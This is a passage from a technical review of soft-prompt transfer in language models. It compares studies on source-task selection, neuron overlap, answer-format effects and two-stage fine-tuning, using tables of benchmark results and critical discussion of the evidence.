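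Trying the 15 most similar prompts gave 80.0, close to the best possible. This is limited evidence that similarity helps, because the best of 15 attempts would beat a single attempt even if the prompts were in random order. The figure of 80.7 is the highest of 48 noisy scores, so it reflects luck as well as good source tasks. Averaging each source task's three runs before picking the best task for each target gives 79.4.

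Across the 48 prompts, similarity had a statistically significant correlation with the gain on only four of the ten targets: STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are), CB, WSC and RTE. On BoolQ, starting from one MNLI prompt removed 19.0% of the errors, even though its similarity was only 0.4. DocNLI was in the same cluster as RTE and had more than twice as many training examples as MNLI, but starting from its prompt lowered RTE's score from 68.7 to 67.4.

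Cosine values are also hard to compare between models. *PANDA* (2022) reports that similarities between prompts tended to be higher on smaller BERT models. Su and colleagues proposed an alternative predictor, based on which neurons two prompts activate. Other methods avoid choosing a single source. *CrossPT* (2025), for example, trains a set of source prompts and uses them all to learn the target's prompt.

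### Shared ability or easier training

Transfer may help because the source and target tasks draw on the same ability, which the source prompt already brings out. Alternatively, the source prompt may be easier to train further because it already makes the model give short, relevant answers, regardless of the ability its source task required. If the model's first outputs are far from any valid answer, gradient descent may fail to find a useful prompt, as with the models in Lester and colleagues' experiments that never learned to output an allowed label.

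The best evidence for this optimization account comes from a prompt trained without task labels. Vu and colleagues trained it to continue text from C4, the collection of web pages on which Google had pretrained T5. The model had already been trained extensively to do this, so the prompt can hardly have brought out an ability specific to GLUE or SuperGLUE. It still raised the GLUE average from 81.2 to 82.0, half the GLUE prompt's gain, and the SuperGLUE average from 66.6 to 67.7, a sixth of the GLUE prompt's gain.

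The C4 prompt helped on six of the ten small targets, but it lowered CB from 92.7 to 83.1, and the overall average fell from 74.7 to 74.1.

If easier training were the whole explanation, the C4 prompt should have done about as well as the MNLI prompt, but it did much worse. MNLI gets the model used to producing labels, while C4 gets it used to writing at length, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the gap. SQuAD was almost as good a source as MNLI, and its answers are phrases from a passage. MNLI and SQuAD both require the model to relate a short text to another text, as do many SuperGLUE tasks. This fits the shared-ability explanation better, although DocNLI requires much the same and brought no gain on average.

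More direct evidence suggests that the prompts trained from scratch could have been better. Vu and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.3, for every task. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. *Residual Prompt Tuning* (2023) tested five learning rates on T5 Large and found that MultiRC did better with low rates, CB did better with high ones, and WiC peaked at one particular rate. Using a single rate for all tasks therefore worsens results on some of them.

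The same paper proposes passing the prompt through a small extra network during training. When this was done, the SuperGLUE average varied by less than 2 points across learning rates from 0.01 to 10. This involved no source task, so at least some of the instability of prompt tuning can be reduced without transfer. Su and colleagues found that starting from trained prompts speeds up training considerably, as expected under both explanations.

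### The gain over a better-tuned baseline

In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated much of the experiment using T5 Base, the same ten targets and 13 of the 16 sources. Before testing transfer, they strengthened the baseline by searching extensively for good training settings for prompts trained from scratch.

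In the table, "best source" is the source task with the highest average over three runs. The 2021 columns are from Vu and colleagues and the 2024 columns from Lin and colleagues.

| Target | Validation examples | From scratch, 2021 | Best source, 2021 | From scratch, 2024 | Best source, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,200 | 73.0 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,000 | 52.9 | 55.6 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
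| STS-B | 1,500 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| WiC | 638 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| CR (sentiment of customer reviews) | 753 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| MRPC | 408 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| RTE | 277 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 79.7 | 80.6 |
| WSC | 104 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is likelier?) | 100 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| CB | 56 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
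| Average | | 74.7 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 79.0 |

The average score with the best source prompt is nearly the same in both studies, but the average from scratch is 2.5 points higher in the later one, so the gain from transfer falls from 4.7 points to 1.8. On BoolQ, CoLA, STS-B, MRPC and RTE, the 2024 prompts trained from scratch score higher than the best transferred prompts of 2021. The gain from using MNLI as an all-purpose source falls from 3.9 points to 0.4.

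The models may differ as well as the settings. Lin and colleagues describe theirs only as T5 Base. The original T5 release was also trained on labelled tasks, unlike the one Vu and colleagues used. If Lin and colleagues used the original release in their 2024 study, that would account for some of their higher baseline.

The 2024 baseline is also worse on some tasks, scoring 8.0 points lower on WSC and 7.1 lower on CB. Its WSC score is 66 out of 104 in all three runs, which suggests that the model gave the same answer to every example. Still, on tasks with at least a few thousand training examples, the results fit the optimization account, in which transfer adds little once training from scratch works well.

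Choosing sources by similarity also helped less than it had in 2021. Starting from the most similar prompt, as measured by the left-hand formula, gained 0.9 points over training from scratch, compared with 1.5 in 2021. Starting from a random source gained 0.4. Lin and colleagues also tried a formula that matches each token of the target prompt with its most similar token in the source prompt and averages the similarities. On a 0–100 measure of how well a method ranks the sources, this second formula scored 82.5, the left-hand formula 81.9 and a random ranking 77.9.

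About two thirds of the remaining gain comes from COPA and CB, which have 400 and 250 training examples. Lin and colleagues found that gains tended towards zero as training sets approached 5,000 examples. This pattern is harder to explain by optimization alone. With only a few hundred examples, many different prompts fit the training data equally well, and starting from a source prompt can lead training to one that also works on new examples.

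These are also the tasks with the least reliable scores. The best source for COPA was a question-answering task in one run, caption similarity in the second and paraphrase detection in the third. The improvement over the baseline score ranged from 8% to 27%. With 100 validation examples, one answer changes the score by a full point, so the order of the sources could easily be due to chance.

Both studies also report scores on the same validation examples that they used to pick checkpoints. In Vu and colleagues' main experiments, a run of 262,144 steps had 524 checkpoints, while a run of 30,000 steps had 60. On a validation set as small as CB's, the best of 524 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 60 even if the extra training doesn't improve the prompt. This inflates differences between long and short runs, such as the 10.1-point gain, but it doesn't favor transfer when both prompts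 train on the target for the same number of steps.

*Task Prompt Vectors* (2024) provides some independent evidence that starting from another task's prompt helps when data is scarce. It subtracts a prompt's random starting values from its trained values to isolate what training changed. In tests on 19 datasets, these differences were effective starting points for similar tasks with little training data. On all three model architectures tested, the differences did not depend on the particular random start. This makes it less likely that a source prompt helps only because its own training started from good random values.

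## Running a prompt unchanged on a different task

Easier training can't explain a good score under direct reuse, because the prompt's training ends with the source task. Su and colleagues tested direct reuse on 17 tasks of six types:

- sentiment: film reviews (IMDB, SST-2 and Movie), laptop reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets
- entailment: MNLI, QNLI and SNLI
- ethical judgement, or whether a sentence is morally acceptable: deontology and justice
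- paraphrase: QQP and MRPC
- question answering: SQuAD and NQ-Open
- summarization: Multi-News and SAMSum

T5 handled all 17 tasks and RoBERTa only the 13 classification tasks.

Every prompt had 100 randomly initialized tokens. On classification tasks, the researchers took the most probable of the target task's verbalizers as the answer. When they ran a sentiment prompt on MNLI, the answer was therefore correct if the right word among "yes", "neutral" and "no" was more probable than the other two, even if "positive" was more probable than all three.

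### Within and between task types

On RoBERTa Large (about 355 million weights) and T5 XXL, prompts generally worked on other tasks of the same type. Some beat the prompt trained on the target task, as the IMDB prompt did on Movie with RoBERTa Large and the restaurant prompt did on laptop reviews with T5 XXL. On tasks of a different type, prompts often scored about the same as random ones.

RoBERTa Base, with about 125 million weights, followed the same pattern. The table gives some of its accuracies, rounded to whole percents. The last column shows what share of the accuracy gap between the random and trained prompts the reused prompt closed.

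| Source | Target | Random prompt | Reused prompt | Trained on target | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Movie | 50 | 82 | 79 | 110% |
| Tweets | Laptop | 2 | 73 | 77 | 95% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 33 | 74 | 81 | 85% |
| Justice | Deontology | 50 | 62 | 73 | 52% |
| QNLI | MNLI | 33 | 48 | 81 | 31% |
| IMDB | Tweets | 40 | 32 | 74 | −24% |
| IMDB | MNLI | 33 | 37 | 81 | 8% |
| MNLI | Deontology | 50 | 50 | 73 | 0% |
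| SST-2 | QQP | 37 | 57 | 87 | 40% |
| MNLI | Restaurant | 1 | 66 | 81 | 81% |

The 13 tasks form 40 source–target pairs within a type and 116 between types. By a count of the rounded scores, the reused prompt beat the random one by more than 5 points in 37 of the 40 within-type pairs. Between types, the reused prompt scored within 5 points of the random one in 87 of the 116 pairs, more than 5 points higher in 23 and more than 5 points lower in 6.

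Most of the 23 exceptions look less like transfer when compared with a model that always gives the same answer. Random prompts scored 2% on laptop reviews and 1% on restaurant reviews, far below chance, so the model must have kept choosing a label that is rarely correct. In the standard test sets, about 53% of the laptop examples and 65% of the restaurant examples are positive. The MNLI prompt scored 53% and 66%, which a model could get by nearly always answering "positive". Eight of the 23 exceptions are on these two tasks, and none of the eight is more than about a point above those shares.

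Another six gains are on QQP, where the scores range from 45% to 60%, below the 63% that always answering "false" would give. The prompts for SST-2, laptop reviews, tweets and SNLI raised the QQP score by 12 to 23 points but lowered the MRPC score by 8 to 24. Most QQP pairs are not paraphrases and most MRPC pairs are, so these prompts could have caused both changes just by making the model answer "false" more often. The nine remaining gains are between 6 and 12 points.

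On T5 XXL, prompts trained for question answering and summarization transferred to sentiment tasks to some extent. A change in the answer the model gives most often could explain part of this, since random prompts on the same model scored below 20% on both laptop and restaurant reviews.

Each task type had its own verbalizers, such as "true" and "false" for paraphrase, so prompts might have failed to transfer between types because of these words. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the test on RoBERTa Base with numbers as the labels for every task. Transfer between types did not generally improve, and they concluded that different types require distinct abilities.

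With numbers as labels, however, the laptop prompt's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 87% to 49%, probably because the same number stood for different sentiments in the two tasks. The laptop and restaurant prompts both scored 63% on QQP and 32% on MRPC, the same as a model that always answers that a pair is not a paraphrase.

A few pairs of different types did improve. The MNLI prompt's accuracy on QQP rose from 50% to 72%, so the difference in answer words had probably hidden some transfer from entailment to paraphrase. The MRPC prompt's accuracy on justice rose from 50% to 69%, matching the prompt trained on justice, and no obvious shared ability explains this. Still, most pairs of different types failed with either set of labels.

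### Starting from the best match

For each target task, Su and colleagues also started further training from the source prompt that had scored highest under direct reuse. They compared this with a random start on final score and steps to convergence, which they defined as 300 steps without improvement. A speedup below 1 in the table means the transferred prompt took longer to converge.

| Model | Target | Random start | Best match | Speedup |
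|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL | Deontology | 87.0 | 95.3 | 29.8 |
| T5 XXL | Laptop | 76.6 | 84.2 | 2.2 |
| T5 XXL | SNLI | 93.4 | 94.0 | 49.9 |
| T5 XXL | QQP | 90.0 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| T5 XXL | Justice | 92.5 | 90.7 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa Large | Restaurant | 83.7 | 85.8 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa Large | QQP | 88.9 | 86.1 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa Large | Justice | 81.0 | 78.2 | 0.7 |

On T5 XXL, starting from a transferred prompt raised the score on 13 of the 17 tasks and lowered it on 4. The average gain was 1.3 points, or 0.4 without deontology and laptop reviews. On RoBERTa Large, 7 of the 13 scores rose, 3 fell and the average did not change.

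The speedups are also uneven. The median speedup was 2.0 times on T5 XXL and 1.1 times on RoBERTa Large, although five tasks on T5 XXL converged at least 12 times faster. On laptop reviews, the transferred prompt matched the final score of the prompt trained from a random start 220 times sooner. The researchers checked progress every 100 steps, so the transferred prompt had probably passed that score by the first check.

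Small differences in these scores mean little, because the T5 XXL prompt trained from scratch on tweets scores 76.2 here but 72.5 elsewhere in the same paper, a larger difference than most of the gains. The large gain on deontology may not depend on a related source. A prompt translated from RoBERTa scored 49.7% on that task at first, no better than a random prompt, but further training raised it to 94.6%. This suggests that the prompt trained from a random start had trained badly.

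### Comparing prompts by the neurons they activate

To find out why some prompts transfer, Su and colleagues looked for a measure of similarity that would predict the direct-reuse scores. Vu and colleagues had compared the prompt vectors. Su and colleagues also compared the prompts' effects in the model's feed-forward networks.

Every layer of a transformer contains such a network, which processes the vector at each position in the text separately. If *x* is that vector, the network computes

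$$h = \max(xW_1^\top + b_1,\, 0), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = hW_2 + b_2$$

where the *W*s and *b*s are fixed weights. The entries of *h* are the network's neurons, and each is either zero (off) or positive (on). Earlier research had linked particular neurons of this kind to particular model behaviors. Neuron overlap compares two prompts in five steps:

1. Give the model only the prompt and a start-of-sentence marker, with no input sentence. RoBERTa also gets a blank to fill in.
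2. Read *h* at the position where the model produces its answer. This is the blank in RoBERTa and the first output position in T5.
3. Replace every positive entry with 1 and leave the zeros.
4. Join the results from the top three layers into one long vector *s*.
5. Do the same for the other prompt and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

For vectors of ones and zeros, the cosine simplifies to

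$$\frac{s_1 \cdot s_2}{\|s_1\|\,\|s_2\|} = \frac{\text{neurons on for both prompts}}{\sqrt{(\text{on for prompt 1}) \times (\text{on for prompt 2})}}$$

Suppose a model has eight neurons, and two prompts produce these activations:

| | Activations | On/off pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9, 0, 2.3, 0.1, 0, 1.4, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0, 1.8, 0, 3.1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

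Each prompt activates four neurons, and the two prompts share three of them, so the overlap is 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. The fourth neuron counts as one of the three shared neurons even though its activation is 0.1 for one prompt and 1.8 for the other.

Even unrelated prompts overlap by chance. If each prompt turned on a random fraction *q* of *m* neurons, two prompts would share about *q*²*m* neurons, and their overlap would be about *q*²*m* / *qm* = *q*. If each turned on a random half, the overlap would be about 0.5. Overlap values are therefore meaningful only in comparison with others from the same layers of the same model.

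The measure takes little compute because it leaves out the input sentence, but this means it captures the model's state before the model has any text to classify. Two prompts that produce the same state at that point could still produce different states once a text is added. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) includes real inputs by filling a written prompt with many different subjects and counting a neuron as active if it is on for more than 20% of them.

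### Telling tasks apart and predicting transfer

Su and colleagues tested whether they could use neuron overlap to distinguish prompts for the same task from prompts for different tasks. They trained three prompts per task from different random starts. The table compares neuron overlap with average cosine similarity, the vector-by-vector measure that Vu and colleagues also used. Values are in percent.

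| Pair of prompts | RoBERTa Large, cosine | RoBERTa Large, overlap | T5 XXL, cosine | T5 XXL, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 1.7 | 39.4 | 4.0 | 62.0 |
| Different tasks, same type | 1.3 | 28.2 | 2.6 | 52.7 |
| Different types | 1.1 | 21.4 | 2.1 | 46.1 |

Both measures put the three groups in the expected order. The cosine values are small partly because of the formula, which would give a prompt of 100 vectors at right angles to each other a score of only 1% against itself. A value of 4.0 therefore doesn't show that two prompts are unrelated. The gap between groups is wider for overlap, but whether overlap is the better measure also depends on how much the values vary within each group, which the averages don't show.

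The other test was whether similarity predicts transfer. For each target, the researchers ranked the source prompts by their similarity to the target's own prompt and again by their direct-reuse scores. They then calculated the rank correlation, which is 100 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. These are the averages over all targets:

| Model | Average cosine | Neuron overlap |
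|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Base | 51.7 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa Large | 44.7 | 49.7 |
| T5 Small | 37.1 | 52.5 |
| T5 Base | 42.4 | 49.1 |
| T5 XXL | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Overlap did better on all five models, but on the two largest its lead was only 5.0 and 3.4 points. On T5 XXL, the lead depends on which layers are used. With neurons from all 24 layers, overlap scored 32.0, slightly below cosine, and with the bottom three it scored 12.4. The researchers chose the top three because those layers differed most between tasks in their own experiments, and that choice may favor overlap somewhat.

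Overlap's whole lead over cosine on both of these models comes from sentiment tasks. On RoBERTa Large, overlap scored 70.9 and cosine 38.2 on the six sentiment targets, but overlap averaged 31.7 and cosine 50.2 on the other seven. Cosine also leads on the 11 non-sentiment targets on T5 XXL, with an average of 39.0 against 33.7 for overlap. Neuron activity therefore predicts transfer better than the prompt's vectors do for sentiment tasks, but not on average for the remaining tasks.

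A moderate correlation is also easy to achieve in this experiment. Most prompts worked on tasks of their own type and failed on others, so any measure that distinguishes task types would rank many sources roughly correctly, even if it could not predict which sentiment prompt works best on which sentiment task. However, the order among the failed prompts is mostly chance, which lowers the correlation for every measure.

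### Why the correlation falls on larger models

The correlation for overlap dropped from 52.5 on T5 Small to 36.9 on T5 XXL. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models are more redundant. A prompt may activate many neurons that the task doesn't need, and these could differ between training runs, which would add noise to the overlap without affecting the score.

To reduce this noise, the researchers kept only the neurons activated by all three prompts trained for each task. The correlation on T5 XXL rose from 36.9 to 46.3, or from 32.0 to 40.0 with all 24 layers.

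The increase shows that some of the activity was specific to single runs. It is weaker evidence that redundancy explains the effect of size, because combining three runs would make almost any measure less noisy. Su and colleagues report the combined measure only for T5 XXL, and if the smaller models gained as much from it, the difference between sizes would remain.

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) offers further evidence that irrelevant neurons weaken the correlation between overlap and transfer. Comparing only skill neurons, whose activity predicts the correct label for a task, raised the average correlation from 0.53 to 0.71 on the tasks tested. The improvement came from selecting neurons by their relevance to the task, which the three-run method does only indirectly.

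### Do prompts stimulate abilities?

Su and colleagues interpret their results to mean that soft prompts stimulate abilities the model already has, distributed among its neurons. The direct-reuse results fit this reading. A prompt trained on SNLI closed 85% of the gap on MNLI without any MNLI training, so it can't have depended entirely on details of SNLI.

The neuron results are weaker evidence than they seem about whether a prompt elicits an ability the model already has or supplies a new one. The model's weights are fixed, so a prompt can change the output only by changing the model's activations. Two prompts that produce different behavior must therefore affect the activations differently in either case. Prompts that taught the model the same new rule for sentiment could also activate the same neurons.

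Overlap may also reflect the answer words. It is measured at the position where the model produces its answer and in the layers closest to the output, where activity is likely to depend on which word comes next. All six sentiment tasks had "positive" and "negative" among their verbalizers, and no other type of task did. Two sentiment prompts could therefore have a high overlap because they lead the model to produce the same words. Measuring overlap between the prompts trained with numbers as labels would help to show how much of it depends on the answer words.

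Correlation can't establish that the shared neurons cause the transfer. A more direct test would be to switch off the neurons that two sentiment prompts share and check whether both prompts lose accuracy while an entailment prompt does not. Su and colleagues did not run such a test.

It is also uncertain whether a set of neurons identifies an ability at all. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) confirms that skill neurons are task-specific in both T5 and RoBERTa. In T5, but not in RoBERTa, the neurons that predicted the labels on ordinary test data also tended to predict them on adversarial examples (examples designed to mislead a model) from the same task. The relevant neurons in RoBERTa therefore seem to depend on the kind of examples as well as on the ability the task requires.

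### An effective prompt near almost any text

The case against judging prompts by their vectors is stronger than these correlations suggest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Prompt Waywardness* that a prompt for a given task can lie next to almost any text, including the description of a different task. They trained prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. For each task they chose 62 irrelevant target texts, including 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection.

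The training had two aims. With *t* for the embeddings of the target text and *L* for its length in tokens, it minimized

$$\text{task loss}(P) + \gamma\, \frac{\|P - t\|^2}{L}$$

The added term penalizes the prompt's distance from the target text. Its weight, γ, is usually 0.01. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary prompt tuning, which the researchers used as the comparison. After training, they replaced each vector in the prompt with its nearest token and measured how well the resulting words matched the target text.

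| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Match with target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AGNews (topic of a news story) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj (is a sentence subjective?) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (type of answer a question needs) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Keeping a prompt close to an irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points. The nearest tokens to one sentiment prompt exactly matched a line of computer code, and the prompt scored 50.5% on SST-5. Using correct task descriptions as target texts lowered accuracy by about 1.5% relative to ordinary prompt tuning, the same as using irrelevant texts.

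Very short prompts were an exception. With four tokens, the match with the target text stayed below 60%. Larger models made it easier to match the text while keeping accuracy high. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) and 0.2% on the largest (1.5 billion).

Khashabi and colleagues explain the result by dividing the embedding space into regions. Each token has a region containing infinitely many vectors that are nearer to it than to any other token. The layers that follow can turn small differences between these vectors into large differences in output. Almost any text can therefore have prompts near it that do quite different things.

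Khashabi and colleagues trained a sentiment prompt and a news-topic prompt towards each of 62 texts. The two prompts for each text have nearly the same nearest tokens and probably lie close together, yet they perform different tasks. Prompts for one task can also lie near 62 different texts and perform about equally well. These results weaken the case for interpreting a prompt by its nearest tokens, as Lester and colleagues did with their BoolQ prompt, and for drawing inferences from the similarity of two prompts.

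However, the training started each prompt at its target text and penalized it for moving away. The experiment proves that misleading prompts exist and are easy to find, but not that ordinary prompt tuning often produces them. Vu and colleagues and Su and colleagues both found that cosine similarity between prompts trained the ordinary way gave some indication of transfer.

One could apply the same test to neuron overlap by training a sentiment prompt while pushing its on/off pattern towards that of an entailment prompt. If accuracy on sentiment hardly fell, high overlap would be no better evidence of a shared ability than closeness in the embedding space.

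## Transfer between tasks that share an answer format

Suppose an experimenter trains a soft prompt on an entailment task with the verbalizers "yes" and "no". In one example, the text is "All the shops on this street close on Mondays", and the model must decide whether it follows that the street's bakery opens on Mondays. The experimenter then reuses the prompt unchanged on two other tasks. The first consists of yes/no questions without a text, such as "Is copper denser than aluminium?" In the second, the model is given the text about the shops again and must choose which of four statements, labelled A to D, follows from it.

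If the prompt encodes a skill at inference, it should help on the multiple-choice task but do little for the question about copper. A prompt that encodes only the form of the expected answer should help on the yes/no questions and fail on the multiple-choice task, perhaps by making the model answer "no" when it should give a letter. A prompt that encodes both could also fail on the multiple-choice task.

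Soft prompts may learn the format of a task's answers. Lester and colleagues found class labels near trained prompt vectors, even when the prompts had started from random numbers or common words. But most transfer experiments can't separate the effect of a shared answer format from that of a shared skill, because related tasks tend to have the same kind of answer.

### Choosing a prompt for T0

Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, varied task and answer format separately. They used T0, a 3-billion-weight version of T5 that other researchers had trained further on 38 datasets phrased as written instructions. Each dataset has several templates, which turn the same example into differently worded instructions with different allowed answers. For a film review, one template might ask whether the reviewer enjoyed the film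 (yes or no), and another whether the review is positive or negative.

The researchers trained a separate 100-token prompt for each template of 29 of these datasets, 230 prompts in all. They chose a prompt for a new task without using any of its labels:

1. For each soft prompt, store 100 training inputs, template wording included, as vectors from a small encoder.
2. Take 32 inputs from the new task and find the ten most similar stored inputs for each.
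3. Count which soft prompt the 320 matches point to most often, and put it before every input of the new task.

This method reuses the soft prompt directly but keeps the new task's written instruction in the input, so the model doesn't depend on the soft prompt to identify the task.

On 11 datasets from task types that T0 had not been trained on, average accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.2%. RTE, the two-way entailment task, gained the most, rising from 64.6% to 71.5%. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult and unusual tests, the average rose from 42.6% to 45.0%. Two of those tasks gained 22.1 and 17.7 points, while the other 12 lost about half a point on average.

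The T0 baselines don't include a control with random prompts. *ZeroPrompt* (2022) reports one for a different model and a set of Chinese tasks. Soft prompts built from the closest source task raised the average from 44.8 to 46.1, and random ones raised it to 46.2. Some of the gain on T0 may therefore not depend on what the chosen prompts had learned.

### The same training data with different answers

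The test of answer format avoids this problem because it compares trained prompts with each other. For RTE, COPA (choosing a cause or effect) and WiC (comparing word meanings), Ye and colleagues took the source dataset that most often supplied the best prompt. From it they picked one prompt whose template had the same answer choices as the target and one with different choices. Both prompts had the same training data and settings. The matching prompt scored higher on all three targets.

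Ye and colleagues then also varied the source task for the two targets with yes/no answers, RTE and WiC, using paraphrase, sentiment and multiple-choice question answering as sources. For each source task, the prompt trained with yes/no answers beat the one trained with other answers. Among the yes/no prompts, the sentiment prompt did best on both targets, although judging reviews seems to have less in common with entailment than recognizing paraphrases does. They conclude that a matching answer format matters more than a similar task.

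Their other results suggest a larger role for task type. When they used the target tasks' labels to find the best candidate prompt for each template, all ten prompts for RTE came from PAWS, a paraphrase dataset. For WiC, eight of ten came from paraphrase datasets and two from sentiment datasets. The WiC results are weak evidence either way, since T0 alone scored 50.7% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Changing the template also usually changes the wording of the question, so the answer choices may not explain the whole difference between matching and non-matching prompts.

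A prompt can shift the balance between the allowed answers, so format can matter even though the researchers, like Su and colleagues, compared only those answers and T0 could not give any other. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.05 when a statement follows from the text, and 0.20 and 0.05 when it doesn't. It answers "yes" both times, although the ratio of "yes" to "no" is 6 in the first case and 4 in the second. A prompt that divides every ratio by 5 makes them 1.2 and 0.8, which raises accuracy from 50% to 100% without making the model any better at telling the two cases apart.

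The scores on CB, the small three-way entailment task, look like the work of such shifts. In one run, the method chose the same soft prompt for all 15 CB templates. That prompt came from multiple-choice questions about social situations. These are accuracies in percent for seven of the templates:

| CB template | T0 alone | With soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "claim true/false/inconclusive" | 50.0 | 67.9 |
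| "GPT-3 style" | 51.8 | 67.9 |
| "MNLI crowdsource" | 8.9 | 39.3 |
| "does this imply" | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| "should assume" | 57.1 | 50.0 |
| "does it follow that" | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| "guaranteed/possible/impossible" | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The prompt raised the score on seven templates, lowered it on six and left two unchanged, with the same 56 CB examples each time. Five templates ended at 50.0%, the score for calling every pair a contradiction. With "guaranteed/possible/impossible" as the answers, every candidate prompt gave 8.9%, the score for calling every pair neutral (five of the 56 are), so any inference skill in those prompts had no visible effect.

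### Giving different tasks one format

Gu, Han and colleagues (2021) created shared formats in *PPT* to make prompt tuning work with very little data. With 32 training examples, prompts trained from scratch on T5 XXL averaged 70.5% accuracy on SST-2, a two-way sentiment task, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. Adding "It was" and a blank after the review, with "good" and "bad" as the label words, raised the average to 87.6%. Accuracy was 76.3% with the two words swapped and 60.0% with "dog" and "cat". The model needed the same skill in all three cases, so a prompt's failure under unfamiliar labels is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill.

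The researchers then sorted classification tasks into three formats and pretrained a prompt for each one on ordinary text:

- For pairs of sentences, the model says whether the second sentence directly follows the first ("yes"), comes from elsewhere in the same document ("maybe") or comes from another document ("no").
- For multiple choice, it picks the sentence that comes next from six options, A to F.
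- For single sentences, it rates sentiment from "terrible" to "great". The labels come from a small RoBERTa model that had trained on a different sentiment dataset.

Each pretrained prompt was the starting point for tuning on the target task's 32 examples. A variant called Unified PPT turns every task into multiple choice, with the class labels as the options, and uses one pretrained prompt for all of them. The table gives scores on T5 XXL, in F1 for CB and accuracy for the rest. RACE-m and RACE-h contain questions from school exams.

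| Target | From scratch | PPT | Unified PPT | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 70.5 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 91.4 |
| SST-5 (five-way sentiment) | 32.3 | 50.2 | 46.0 | 40.6 |
| RACE-m | 34.7 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| RACE-h | 31.6 | 53.0 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| BoolQ | 61.0 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 80.8 |
| RTE | 53.5 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| CB | 50.7 | 71.2 | 82.2 | 86.5 |

Across all the targets, including seven Chinese tasks tested on another model, the unified format did better than the separate formats on seven and worse on seven. Its losses on RACE may come from the pretraining, in which the number of options varied from 2 to 16. They can't come from converting the task to multiple choice, since RACE is already in that format.

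The sentiment tasks allow a rough comparison between training on the answer format and training on the skill itself. The unified prompt had no sentiment training before it was tuned on the 32 examples, yet it beat training from scratch on SST-5 by 13.7 points. The prompt already trained on five-way sentiment scored 4.2 points higher still. The difference between the two prompts was similar on a Chinese five-way task, at 4.0 points, but on two-way sentiment the additional training brought no advantage in either language.

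The unified format helped most on tasks with many labels. On TNews, which sorts Chinese news items into 14 topics, a prompt trained from scratch in multiple-choice format scored 11.8%, only a little above guessing. With pretraining it scored 50.6%. This gain may have come from more than the shared format. Gu and colleagues' pretraining contained no topic labels, but four of the five wrong options in the basic version of the pretraining task came from other documents. The model could rule most of them out by their subject matter, which takes a similar skill to sorting news by topic.

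With full training sets, the advantage almost disappeared. The SST-2 score rose from 96.8% when training from scratch to 97.0% with the unified prompt, while the CB score fell from 94.3% to 92.9%. Apparently, a prompt can learn the format from the target task's own data when there is enough of it.

### Keeping the format out of the weights

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, measured how early a model learns the answer format. They fine-tuned all 13 billion weights of an mT5 model on RTE, with "True" and "False" as the answers. After 300 steps, the model answered 90% of trivia questions with one of those two words, even though each input included a worked example with a proper answer.

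They also computed the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, on real RTE examples and on the same inputs with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels have no relation to the inputs, so the model can learn from them only which answers to give and how often. At the start of training, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was close to 1, so the model learned little besides format in the first steps. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2.

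The researchers therefore trained in two stages. They first trained a soft prompt on RTE with the model's weights frozen, expecting the prompt to capture the answer format. Then they froze the prompt and fine-tuned the weights with the prompt attached. They removed the prompt for tasks with another format.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE | Two-stage training on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
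| RTE | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| XSum (summarization) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| CB | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |

Two-stage training preserved the model's ability to answer trivia questions and summarize. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than two-stage training only on CB, which has nearly the same answers as RTE. In a similar experiment, fine-tuning on English–French translation lowered the English–German score from 3.97 to 0.67, and the researchers show the model answering in French. With two-stage training, the score rose to 15.52, so the weights had improved at translation in general, while the prompt had learned much of the tendency to write in French.

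The prompt's training was essential. Fine-tuning with a fixed random prompt left TriviaQA at 0.83, and training the prompt and the weights together left it at 0.75.

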